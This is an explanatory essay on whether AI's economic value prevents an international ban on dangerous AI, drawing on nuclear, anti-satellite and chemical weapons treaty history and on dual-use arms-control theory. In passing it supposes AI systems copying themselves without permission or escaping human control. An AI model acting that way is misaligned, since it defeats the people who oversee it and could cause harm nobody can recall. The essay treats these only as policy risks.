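# Do AI's economic stakes prevent an international ban on dangerous AI?

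## The argument that AI is too valuable to ban

Proposals for an international ban on dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) target systems that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or by escaping human control. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts who may acquire nuclear weapons, but no binding international agreement limits what AI systems may be able to do. A common explanation is that AI is worth too much to too many parts of the economy for any government to accept limits on it, whereas nuclear and chemical weapons were narrow military technologies that states could restrict without disrupting industry.

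As of December 2026, the closest governments have come to negotiating a treaty that limits AI is in talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In September, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument on these weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The place to begin was the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, but the conference ended on November 21 without opening negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and that states settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal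 status is undecided. More than 100 countries had pushed for a binding agreement, and the new target date is 2028, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). Europe has two legal texts on AI in general: the EU's AI Act, which applies within the EU, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024. Neither limits how capable AI systems can be. Governments also haven't agreed on the prohibitions that the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open appeal, called for by the end of 2026.

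### The premises

The economic explanation can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology: most of the economy can use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions, as electricity did.
2. States expect growth, higher productivity and strong national companies from it.
3. A binding international limit would put those gains at risk.
4. So states refuse binding limits.

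The conclusion needs one more assumption, which usually goes unstated: governments must rate the gains above the harm that a limit would prevent.

The fullest published case that AI's generality stands in the way of a ban is *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by the defense analysts Lamberth and Scharre. They argue that AI is more like electricity than like a submarine or a blinding laser, and that banning all of it would be like 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization." Very little of their reasoning is about money. They say a general-purpose technology is hard to control because many actors would have to agree, nobody can say exactly what counts as AI, AI is still changing, and outsiders cannot see what software a weapon runs. These problems could defeat a treaty even if nobody's profits were at stake. Political scientists have a theory that the difficulty of controlling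 a technology depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how widely both sectors use it. The claim in premises 2 and 3, that governments hold back from a ban for the sake of the economic gains, needs separate evidence.

The contrast with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Lamberth and Scharre point out that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have widely renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. They attribute this to nuclear weapons' greater military value. So value does obstruct bans, but in this example it is military rather than economic value, and nuclear weapons were harder to give up even though their purpose is narrowly military.

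### How far AI is a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general purpose technology" its standard definition in 1995, using three criteria. As Jovanovic and Rousseau summarize the first two, the technology should spread to most sectors, and it should improve over time, which keeps lowering costs for its users. The third is that it makes further inventions easier.

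Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8% said they had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share had reached 24.6% by early October, according to a chart of the same survey in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the May figure with two much higher ones. In September, 55.9% of US businesses whose spending passes through the payments firm Ramp paid for an AI product. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents across 97 countries reported regular AI use somewhere in their organization.

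These figures differ mostly because they count different things. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, and Ramp's data cover only its own customers, whereas the Census figure counts a corner shop as much as a bank. Weighting firms by employment closes some of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that around the turn of the year 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. For the argument about bans, the spread of use across industries matters more than the national average. In May the Census Bureau found that AI was used by 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% even in retail. A limit that made AI services worse would therefore affect very different industries, though only a minority of the firms in each.

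AI easily meets the second mark. Lamberth and Scharre note that the computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. This measure is close to the one Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had in mind. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports an international standard but expects any such standard to need revisiting within a year or two because AI is still changing so quickly.

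Further inventions are the hardest of the three marks to measure, and much of AI's economic value depends on them. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts general-purpose technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. After that, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. In mid-2025, the paper still called AI's effect on the process of innovation "a crucial open question." A ban would cost a state a one-time gain if AI resembles the light bulb, but the loss would compound with every year of delay if AI leads to further inventions. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), an OECD paper, concludes from early evidence that generative AI appears to show all three marks, and it expects large productivity gains to come notably through the inventions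 that follow from it.

Premise 1 seems safe, then, but most of the benefits have yet to arrive. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. These findings don't refute premise 2, which is about what states expect. But a government that agreed to a ban today would mostly be giving up predicted gains rather than current ones, and forecasts of AI growth vary a great deal.

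### What governments say they are protecting

The United States has come close to stating the argument as official policy. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, President Donald Trump credited the country's lead in AI partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. The order's section on the most capable models expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licensing of new models. In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" in place of "globalist," which would broaden the objection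 to include domestic regulation.

This is good evidence that a major power refuses limits and gives the health of its industry as a reason, but weaker evidence that industry is *the* reason. Hürriyet Daily News also noted Trump's repeated warning that international governance could hold the US back in its race with China, and a president worried only about that race would say much the same things about stifling innovation. China has a large AI industry to protect too, yet Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping used the same occasion to call for cooperation on AI safety. Calling for cooperation is easy, though, and falls far short of accepting a binding limit.

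Rivalry between states, the difficulty of verifying compliance and the lack, so far, of an AI disaster could each explain why there is no treaty, either instead of AI's economic value or alongside it. The failure of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons gives these explanations some support, because a rule on those weapons would not affect office software or medical imaging.

### Three kinds of limit

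"Banning dangerous AI" can mean at least three things, and premise 3 is much more plausible for one of them than for the other two.

A *capability limit* is a rule on how powerful an AI system may be, or on how much computing may go into training it, whatever its purpose. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, has proposed one. In Fauchet's summary, developers would agree on common limits and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. The economic argument is strongest against this kind of rule, because it would deny better models to every customer, from banks to retailers. But existing models would stay on sale, so the economic cost would depend on how much of the expected growth needs models that nobody has built yet, and on how long the limit stays in place.

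A *use ban* forbids people to apply AI to a named purpose. The EU, for instance, prohibits social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct or character and treating them worse for a low score. Such a ban gives up roughly the value of the forbidden use, so AI's generality here weakens the argument that it is too valuable to ban. A technology with thousands of uses can lose one without much damage. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that a general ban would work but think narrow ones are possible. Their best precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlaws laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on a laser's power, so it did not threaten makers of other lasers. They also reviewed the many attempts between 1868 and 1938 to restrain industrial-age weapons. States tried to restrict poison gas without restricting chemistry, and submarines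 and bombing without restricting the engine. Several of these rules collapsed in war because of how the weapons worked in battle, not because states had difficulty sparing civilian uses. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the law required, exposed itself to attack. An earlier study from the same think-tank circle, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), adds that the laser ban lasted partly because it was narrow enough to take little away from armies, which may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

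A *behavior ban* is a rule that an AI system must never do a named thing, such as copy itself without permission. It is hard to think of a customer who would pay for that behavior, so premise 3 seems barely to apply. But if regulators required proof that a model *could not* copy itself, and developers could not provide it for their most capable models, those models would stay off the market. The behavior ban would then act as a capability limit and cost as much as one.

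### Two kinds of cost

That complication is a reason to distinguish two burdens of a ban. The first is the loss of whatever is forbidden, such as a product that a company may no longer sell or a model it may no longer train. The second comes from checking compliance, because inspectors take up time, interrupt work, and may learn things that a company or an army would rather keep private.

Lamberth and Scharre take the military version of the second cost from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that enough transparency to reassure a rival may also show the rival where to strike. Inspections could also expose commercial secrets, since an inspector who knows enough about a model to certify it may know enough to help a competitor. Periodic visits prove little about software, because a state could change the code after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build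 a missile. As remedies, Lamberth and Scharre consider continuous monitoring, which is even more intrusive, and building the permitted functions into hardware that nobody can rewrite. They also mention methods that might one day verify what a program does without revealing its contents.

Even a voluntary scheme inside one country has to deal with companies' concerns about their secrets. Trump's June order called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The access is subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, which suggests that the drafters expected such concerns.

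The cost of what a treaty forbids and the cost of checking compliance need not rise together. A ban on self-copying forbids nothing that anyone sells, but checking it might mean examining a company's most valuable code. A cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, could forbid a great deal. Yet inspectors might check much of it by tracking chips and data centers, which Lamberth and Scharre regard as easier to control than software. An industry that objects to a treaty may have either cost in mind. The difference matters to negotiators because better inspection methods can reduce only the cost of checking.

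### Five questions for every case

Older treaties that touched large civilian industries, and the AI rules that governments have negotiated since 2021, offer a way to test the argument. The same five questions apply to each:

1. What did the proposal set out to limit?
2. What commerce was at stake?
3. How did the negotiators spare lawful business?
4. What did industry do?
5. What did states agree to in the end?

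The second and fifth answers test the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. If states accepted a binding limit on something with a large civilian market, high economic stakes alone do not prevent agreement, and the third answer may explain how they reached one. Where talks failed, the fourth answer matters more. If companies with a lot to lose fought the limit hard, that would fit the economic argument, although governments can also refuse on industry's behalf before any company asks. If the companies were indifferent or in favor, rivalry or verification is the more likely cause.

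## Nuclear technology and anti-satellite weapons: when civilian use blocks arms control

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, so governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had to deal with a civilian industry from the start. This weakens the claim that nuclear weapons were easier to restrict than AI because they were narrowly military. Governments still agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Ten years later, the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which damage or destroy satellites. Civilian spacecraft were an obstacle there too, and the talks failed.

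In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain both outcomes. They point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot prevent agreement. Their theory builds on the trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets, which Vaynman described with Andrew Coe.

### What inspectors must see, and what else they would learn

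Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical form, development path, deployment and speed of conversion. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a freighter lacks, and shipyards build the two by different methods. Even similar technologies can be deployed differently. By the 1970s the superpowers kept long-range missiles in underground silos at remote sites but launched space rockets from well-known pads above ground. If civilian equipment takes a long time to convert to military use, rivals have more time to notice. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a cheater can pass off military work as civilian, so other states need better spying or more intrusive inspections.

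Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe measure it by the technology's range of uses and the cost of producing one more unit. Both measures come from the economics of general-purpose technologies. The more integrated a technology is, the more damage an inspection can do. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones, and inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check compliance. They might learn how the company designs its power systems, which would help foreign competitors. They might also learn how the country would produce military drones in a war, which would help an enemy choose targets. Inspectors would learn much less of this kind at a nuclear power station, because reactors have little in common with the rest of the economy or the army.

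Civilian industry matters in this theory mainly because it has secrets. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces, and almost as much about economic power. The theory therefore focuses on the secrets a country could expose by letting others check its compliance. It mostly leaves aside the profits the country would lose if a treaty banned a product outright.

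### Four zones

High or low scores on the two dimensions give four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe tested these combinations on all 24 technologies that, by their count, states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 yield 29 episodes. For each episode, they wrote a case study, scored both dimensions, and compared the scores with the record of negotiations.

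| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Expected prospects | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | High | Low | Best | 2 episodes (long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites), with agreements on both |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Modest, with intrusive inspections | 6 episodes, with agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
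| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Modest, with limited inspections or none | 16 episodes, mostly conventional weapons, all with some agreement, though in three cases only one that victors imposed on a defeated country |
| Dead zone | Low | High | Worst | 5 episodes, with no agreements on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or satellites after 1970, and a biological weapons treaty without verification |

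Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. Later, the missiles went into silos and space rockets grew larger, so US intelligence could distinguish them. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the 1970s.

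Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. None counts against it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same researchers scored the technologies and judged the outcomes, and the codebook in their online appendix has no fixed formula for weighing the attributes against one another. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical scores: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe place the chemical case in the detection zone and the biological case in the dead zone, so the scores alone could not have predicted that the chemical treaty would have inspections and the biological treaty would not.

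The individual histories are better evidence than the tally, partly because the predictions are vague. The failed missile freeze and the successful Non-Proliferation Treaty both count as strong support for the same hypothesis, since "modest" prospects fit either result. The dead zone matters most for AI, but states considered limits and failed to agree in only three of its five episodes (cyber weapons, drones and satellites).

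### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's civilian bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The commerce at stake was nuclear power, and the same equipment could produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Most power stations need uranium that contains 3–5% of the isotope U-235, and the plant that enriches it can keep enriching it until it is fit for a weapon. Reprocessing spent fuel yields plutonium, which can go into certain reactors or into a bomb. In 1955 an American official wrote that many countries could produce large quantities of material equally useful for peace or war, and added, "This is not a pleasant prospect." By 1968 the State Department had concluded that the countries with the most developed civilian programs would be nearest to a bomb.

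Negotiators protected the civilian nuclear industry by banning nuclear weapons but not the underlying technology. Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. William Foster, the lead American negotiator, told the Senate that it was "not possible" to define more comprehensively what was forbidden. Enrichment and reprocessing stayed legal, provided that states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting material to bombs.

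Those checks worried industrial countries. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage in Western nuclear plants. President Lyndon Johnson tried to calm such fears by offering to put all peaceful American nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection too. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had described how inspectors might monitor a centrifuge enrichment plant from the perimeter of its buildings, by measuring the electricity and uranium that went in and the product and waste that came out.

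Vaynman and Volpe stress that the West Germans raised no security risk beyond the nuclear program. Total access to a country's reactors would reveal little about its tanks or aircraft. Inspections even benefited Bonn, because they let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

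The usual contrast between nuclear technology and AI is therefore half right. Nuclear technology was never purely military, and the prospect of a valuable civilian industry did not prevent a binding treaty. But nuclear technology was more specialized and more isolated than AI is. It produced electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, at great expense and mostly on separate sites.

Isolation helps explain why states could tolerate inspections, but not why they wanted a treaty. Other scholars emphasize that the superpowers pressed weaker countries to join, or that those countries won concessions in return. Under the treaty, the five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons and had no duty to accept inspections. An agreement to limit the most capable AI would have to bind the leading countries themselves, which is much harder.

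Sparing the civilian nuclear industry also left a gap in arms control. India used plutonium from a nominally civilian program for its first nuclear test in 1974. Supplier countries then tried to restrict trade in the most sensitive technology, but several refused formal limits, and the final guidelines called only for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment. In AI terms, the Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles a use ban backed by inspections. The closest nuclear equivalent of a capability limit would be a cap on enrichment, which states have accepted mainly in deals with individual countries, such as the 2015 agreement with Iran. On this point, nuclear history gives the economic argument some support, because states gave up the weapon much more readily than the technology behind it.

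### The anti-satellite talks

Early satellites were easy to tell apart because they did few things and their orbits and radio signals usually revealed their purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials trusted their own intelligence services to spot a serious violation.

During the 1970s, engineers built spacecraft that could maneuver and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and by the 1980s shipping firms and surveyors were using commercial satellites too. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, space technology had moved from the permissive zone to the dead zone.

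President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons, and talks opened in Helsinki in June 1978. NZPA-Reuter reported in *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* (1978) that the United States apparently trailed the Soviet Union in this field and that the Pentagon had just asked Congress for $73 million to develop techniques for space warfare. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans refused because they considered it a civilian vehicle, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that it would never be used as a weapon. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. State Department historians blame the talks' failure on the dispute over the Shuttle and the difficulty of defining an anti-satellite capability.

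In the early 1980s the Soviets made new proposals, which President Ronald Reagan's administration rejected. In 1984 the administration argued to Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help in principle, but giving the Soviets access to American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing sensitive information and could harm civil uses of space. Another round of talks in the late 1980s also ended without a ban.

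The best evidence that the technology itself was an obstacle is that the same two governments accepted elaborate missile inspections around that time, in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. Mutual distrust alone cannot explain why they could agree to inspect missiles but not satellites.

The technological explanation is less convincing for the first round of talks. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1979) records that in May the Secretary of State told the Soviet ambassador that the talks, by then in Vienna, were "making progress" and that the delegations had begun a joint draft. Diplomats often sound optimistic before a summit, but a joint draft suggests that the negotiators did not yet consider the Shuttle problem hopeless. Relations between the two countries collapsed after the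 Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

In the 1980s the United States also had other reasons to avoid a ban. It was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985, and Reagan's missile-defense program included plans for weapons in space. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always object that it is unverifiable. Vaynman and Volpe isolate the effect of technology by assuming that all else is equal. That is reasonable for building a theory, but it cannot show how much of this failure was due to the Shuttle and how much to Afghanistan or missile defense.

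Companies hardly appear in Vaynman and Volpe's account of the talks. The Shuttle belonged to the US government, and the secrets Washington most wanted to protect were military. The talks' failure is therefore weak evidence that commercial value stops treaties, but it shows that civilian technology can obstruct a ban even if no company objects. The superpowers did accept a narrower limit in their strategic arms treaties, which left anti-satellite weapons legal but forbade each side to interfere with the other's means of verification. Many people interpret this as a ban on attacking reconnaissance satellites.

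### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The differences between military and civilian AI systems are likely to lie in their code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. But the same methods will run in many weapons and products, so access to one system could expose secrets about others. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states will therefore refuse that access, even if they agree that both sides would gain from restraint.

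This forecast goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data. They excluded technologies that are not weapons in themselves, such as electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers, and they describe AI as one of these enabling technologies. Their appendix roughly scores 12 of the excluded technologies, ten of them as both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No arms control agreement limits any of the 12. Vaynman and Volpe caution against counting these cases as support, because states had little to gain from limiting electricity or railroads. States would have much more to gain from limiting AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

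The theory also assumes that a treaty tries to spare civilian use, so inspectors must tell military AI from civilian AI. Under a capability limit, inspectors would need to know only whether a developer had exceeded the limit, but the limit would also apply to civilian businesses. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who works at OpenAI, applies the theory to foundation models, the large models on which many applications are built. Hickey finds that data, algorithms and computing power all serve both military and civilian ends, but that computing power offers the best chance of telling the two uses apart. Whether inspectors could distinguish the training of a frontier model from ordinary computing is a separate technical question.

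Vaynman and Volpe returned to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They still place it in the dead zone. They reject an "IAEA for AI" because effective inspections would probably require developers to disclose their algorithms and training data. Instead, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware or giving it verifiable watermarks. They take long-range rockets as their model, which became easy to identify because of choices governments made for other reasons.

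The cartel's proponents argue that companies would join to sell to governments and to avoid exclusion from important markets. They acknowledge that the plan works only if cheating brings no large or lasting advantage and the rules do not reveal companies' private information. The second condition would be hard to meet, since the cartel would also audit military AI systems and monitor how members develop them. Even a successful cartel would mainly preserve the option of limiting particular weapons later, without capping AI's capabilities.

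### Rules on conduct

The 2023 article concludes that states may do better to manage behaviors than to limit capabilities when a technology falls into the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe mean the behavior of states, which others can judge by its effects, so their advice is closer to a use ban than to a rule about what an AI system may do on its own.

There are precedents for restricting how weapons are used without banning the weapons themselves. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production. The strategic arms treaties protected reconnaissance satellites without outlawing the weapons that could hit them. Neither rule required inspecting factories or spacecraft, and neither burdened civilian industry much.

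Vaynman and Volpe concede that under such rules states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, a risk they think "may be tolerable." It may well be for an attack on a satellite, since the prospect of retaliation may deter the attacker. That risk is much harder to accept for the dangers behind the calls for an AI ban. Nobody can recall an engineered pathogen after its release, and if an AI system escapes human control, governments may no longer be able to enforce anything. To prevent such harms, a rule has to stop people from building or releasing the dangerous system. Governments would then have to check what developers are doing beforehand, which would bring back the problem of protecting commercial and military secrets.

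## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and obliges members to destroy any they own. Its negotiators had to deal with an industry of tens of thousands of plants. Nearly all the chemicals used in such weapons also go into products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints, so a satellite photograph of a factory shows very little about whether it makes weapons. International inspectors therefore visit ordinary commercial plants. Earlier treaties had affected private companies only slightly, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

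Chemical weapons are a narrow military product, but the industry that could make them was very large. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants, roughly a third of the world's capacity. They shipped products worth $292 billion in 1991 and employed nearly 850,000 people. The country also had a trade surplus in chemicals of about $16 billion in 1992, when its trade in goods as a whole ran a deficit of $96 billion.

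### A ban by purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention." The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The article also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose, so a laboratory could justify holding a few grams of nerve agent for research, but not a warehouse full of it.

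The criterion spares lawful business without a list of exemptions, and it also covers poisons invented after diplomats wrote the treaty. The ban applies whether or not a chemical is on the treaty's lists. In the ratification debate of April 1997, Senator James Inhofe, who opposed the convention, mistakenly warned that Russia had developed a weapon from unlisted chemicals, "so they would not be covered by this," according to the Congressional Record (1997). He was closer to right about routine inspections, which do depend on the lists. Members added the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists had developed, to the lists only in 2019, after an attack with one of them in Salisbury, England.

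In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. Chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s. They hoped it would lead to new painkillers but gave up because it was too dangerous. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague, replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the ban covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical is natural or synthetic.

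### Rules that ease as civilian use grows

Inspectors can't work out where to look from a ban by purpose alone, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by danger and commercial use, and a residual category for other organic chemicals. The table combines the rules, as described by the Office of Technology Assessment, with the average effort per inspection, calculated from 2024 figures in an OPCW report (2025). An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

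| Category | Civilian use | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Notice of a routine inspection | Inspector-days per inspection, 2024 | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their final precursors | Low or none | 100 grams | 24 hours | 21 | Banned |
| Schedule 2: other potential agents and key precursors | Low to moderate | 1 kilogram to 1 metric ton | 48 hours | 18 | Banned since 2000 |
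| Schedule 3: older agents and other precursors | High | 30 metric tons | 120 hours | 10 | Allowed with a certificate of lawful use |
| Other organic chemicals | High | 30 or 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 8 | No restriction |

The convention caps quantities only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than one metric ton of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Companies may make as much of any other chemical as they can lawfully sell.

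Phosgene shows how the rules work together. Armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics and pesticides. Article II lets a plastics factory have as much phosgene as it needs, but the gas counts as a chemical weapon if its owner means to poison people with it. Because phosgene is on Schedule 3, a site that produces more than 30 metric tons a year must declare its output, and one that produces more than 200 may receive a routine inspection. Inspectors can stay for up to 24 hours and come at most twice a year. They check that the site's activities match its declaration and that it isn't making anything on Schedule 1. The convention doesn't restrict phosgene exports to other members, but a non-member must first certify that the purpose is lawful.

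Chlorine, which Germany used in 1915 in the first gas attacks of World War I, is regulated even more lightly. It is on none of the schedules, although Vaynman and Volpe describe it as a Schedule 3 chemical. It also contains no carbon, so it isn't an organic chemical, and a plant that makes only chlorine has nothing to declare. Using chlorine as a weapon is still as illegal as using nerve gas.

### Protecting trade secrets

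Companies worried more about the inspectors than about the ban. In its testimony on the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the US Business and Industrial Council warned a Senate committee that foreign governments could plant intelligence officers on inspection teams to steal company formulas. The council spoke for more than 1,000 firms, most of them family-owned.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, said at the same hearing that inspections threatened makers of specialty chemicals more than makers of bulk chemicals. Makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene can buy or license their production methods, and they compete on the size and location of their plants. Dixie made specialty chemicals in small batches, using methods it had developed itself. An inspector who watched one of its reactors would learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction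 time, he said, and the company's advantage "would be gone forever."

Trial inspections gave both sides evidence. Governments had experimented with them for years, and the archive CBW Events lists an Australian paper from June 1986 on a trial in the chemical industry. American companies also tested the draft procedures, and their trade association concluded that the companies could accept them. But Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official, told the senators that in a mock inspection at an industrial plant, soil and water samples from outside the buildings revealed the product and some details of the production process.

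The convention addresses these fears mainly by limiting what inspectors can see and ask for. Its annex on confidentiality requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs and to protect what it receives. Governments can reject individual inspectors in advance and negotiate agreements on where inspectors may go at particular sites. Companies can cover sensitive equipment.

A member that suspects cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. During the inspection, the inspected country may use "managed access", which lets it lock away papers and cover equipment, but it must then try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. No member requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

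The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might increase the risk of industrial espionage only slightly, since spies had many other ways to get company secrets. It also noted that American negotiators often talked about protecting business information, though shielding military and intelligence sites was much harder. So a government that cites company secrets in treaty talks may mostly be worried about its military and intelligence secrets.

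### From opponent to supporter

The American chemical industry had earlier opposed a much weaker rule, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned only the use of chemical weapons. Part of the industry had made poison gas during the First World War, and the industry lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the protocol. The United States didn't ratify it until 1975. By then, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had persuaded chemical companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

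In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members came to own more than 90% of American chemical capacity, began to support talks on a complete ban. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons: the industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no sales to lose; it expected a better treaty if it helped with the drafting; and opposing a ban would have looked terrible.

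Inspections still divided the world's main producers in the late 1980s, despite support for a global ban on chemical weapons. In September 1989, Australia brought governments and companies together in Canberra, where industry representatives speaking for about 95% of world chemical production promised to help achieve a ban. One delegate called it the first time the global industry had "ever made a statement on anything," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. The last holdouts were developing countries, which feared that a ban would slow their economic growth.

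The Canberra conference was one of several causes of progress. Within days, President George H. W. Bush used a speech at the United Nations to propose eliminating chemical weapons stockpiles. Hawke (1989), Australia's prime minister, counted this proposal among three advances in about a week. The end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of gas against Iran also made governments more willing to finish talks that had dragged on since the early 1970s. But the conference produced a standing industry forum, which met regularly in Geneva and helped write the inspection procedures.

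In June 1991 the forum's member associations proposed random inspections of every plant in the world capable of making warfare agents or their precursors, which was further than governments wanted to go. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made known dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. Inspecting all capable plants would spread the burden more evenly among competitors and make it harder to hide a weapons program in an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea at first, then realized that it would expose sensitive military sites and pushed for a narrower definition. Some developing countries did the same to protect their young chemical industries. The final text covers more plants than the earlier draft, but fewer than the associations had proposed.

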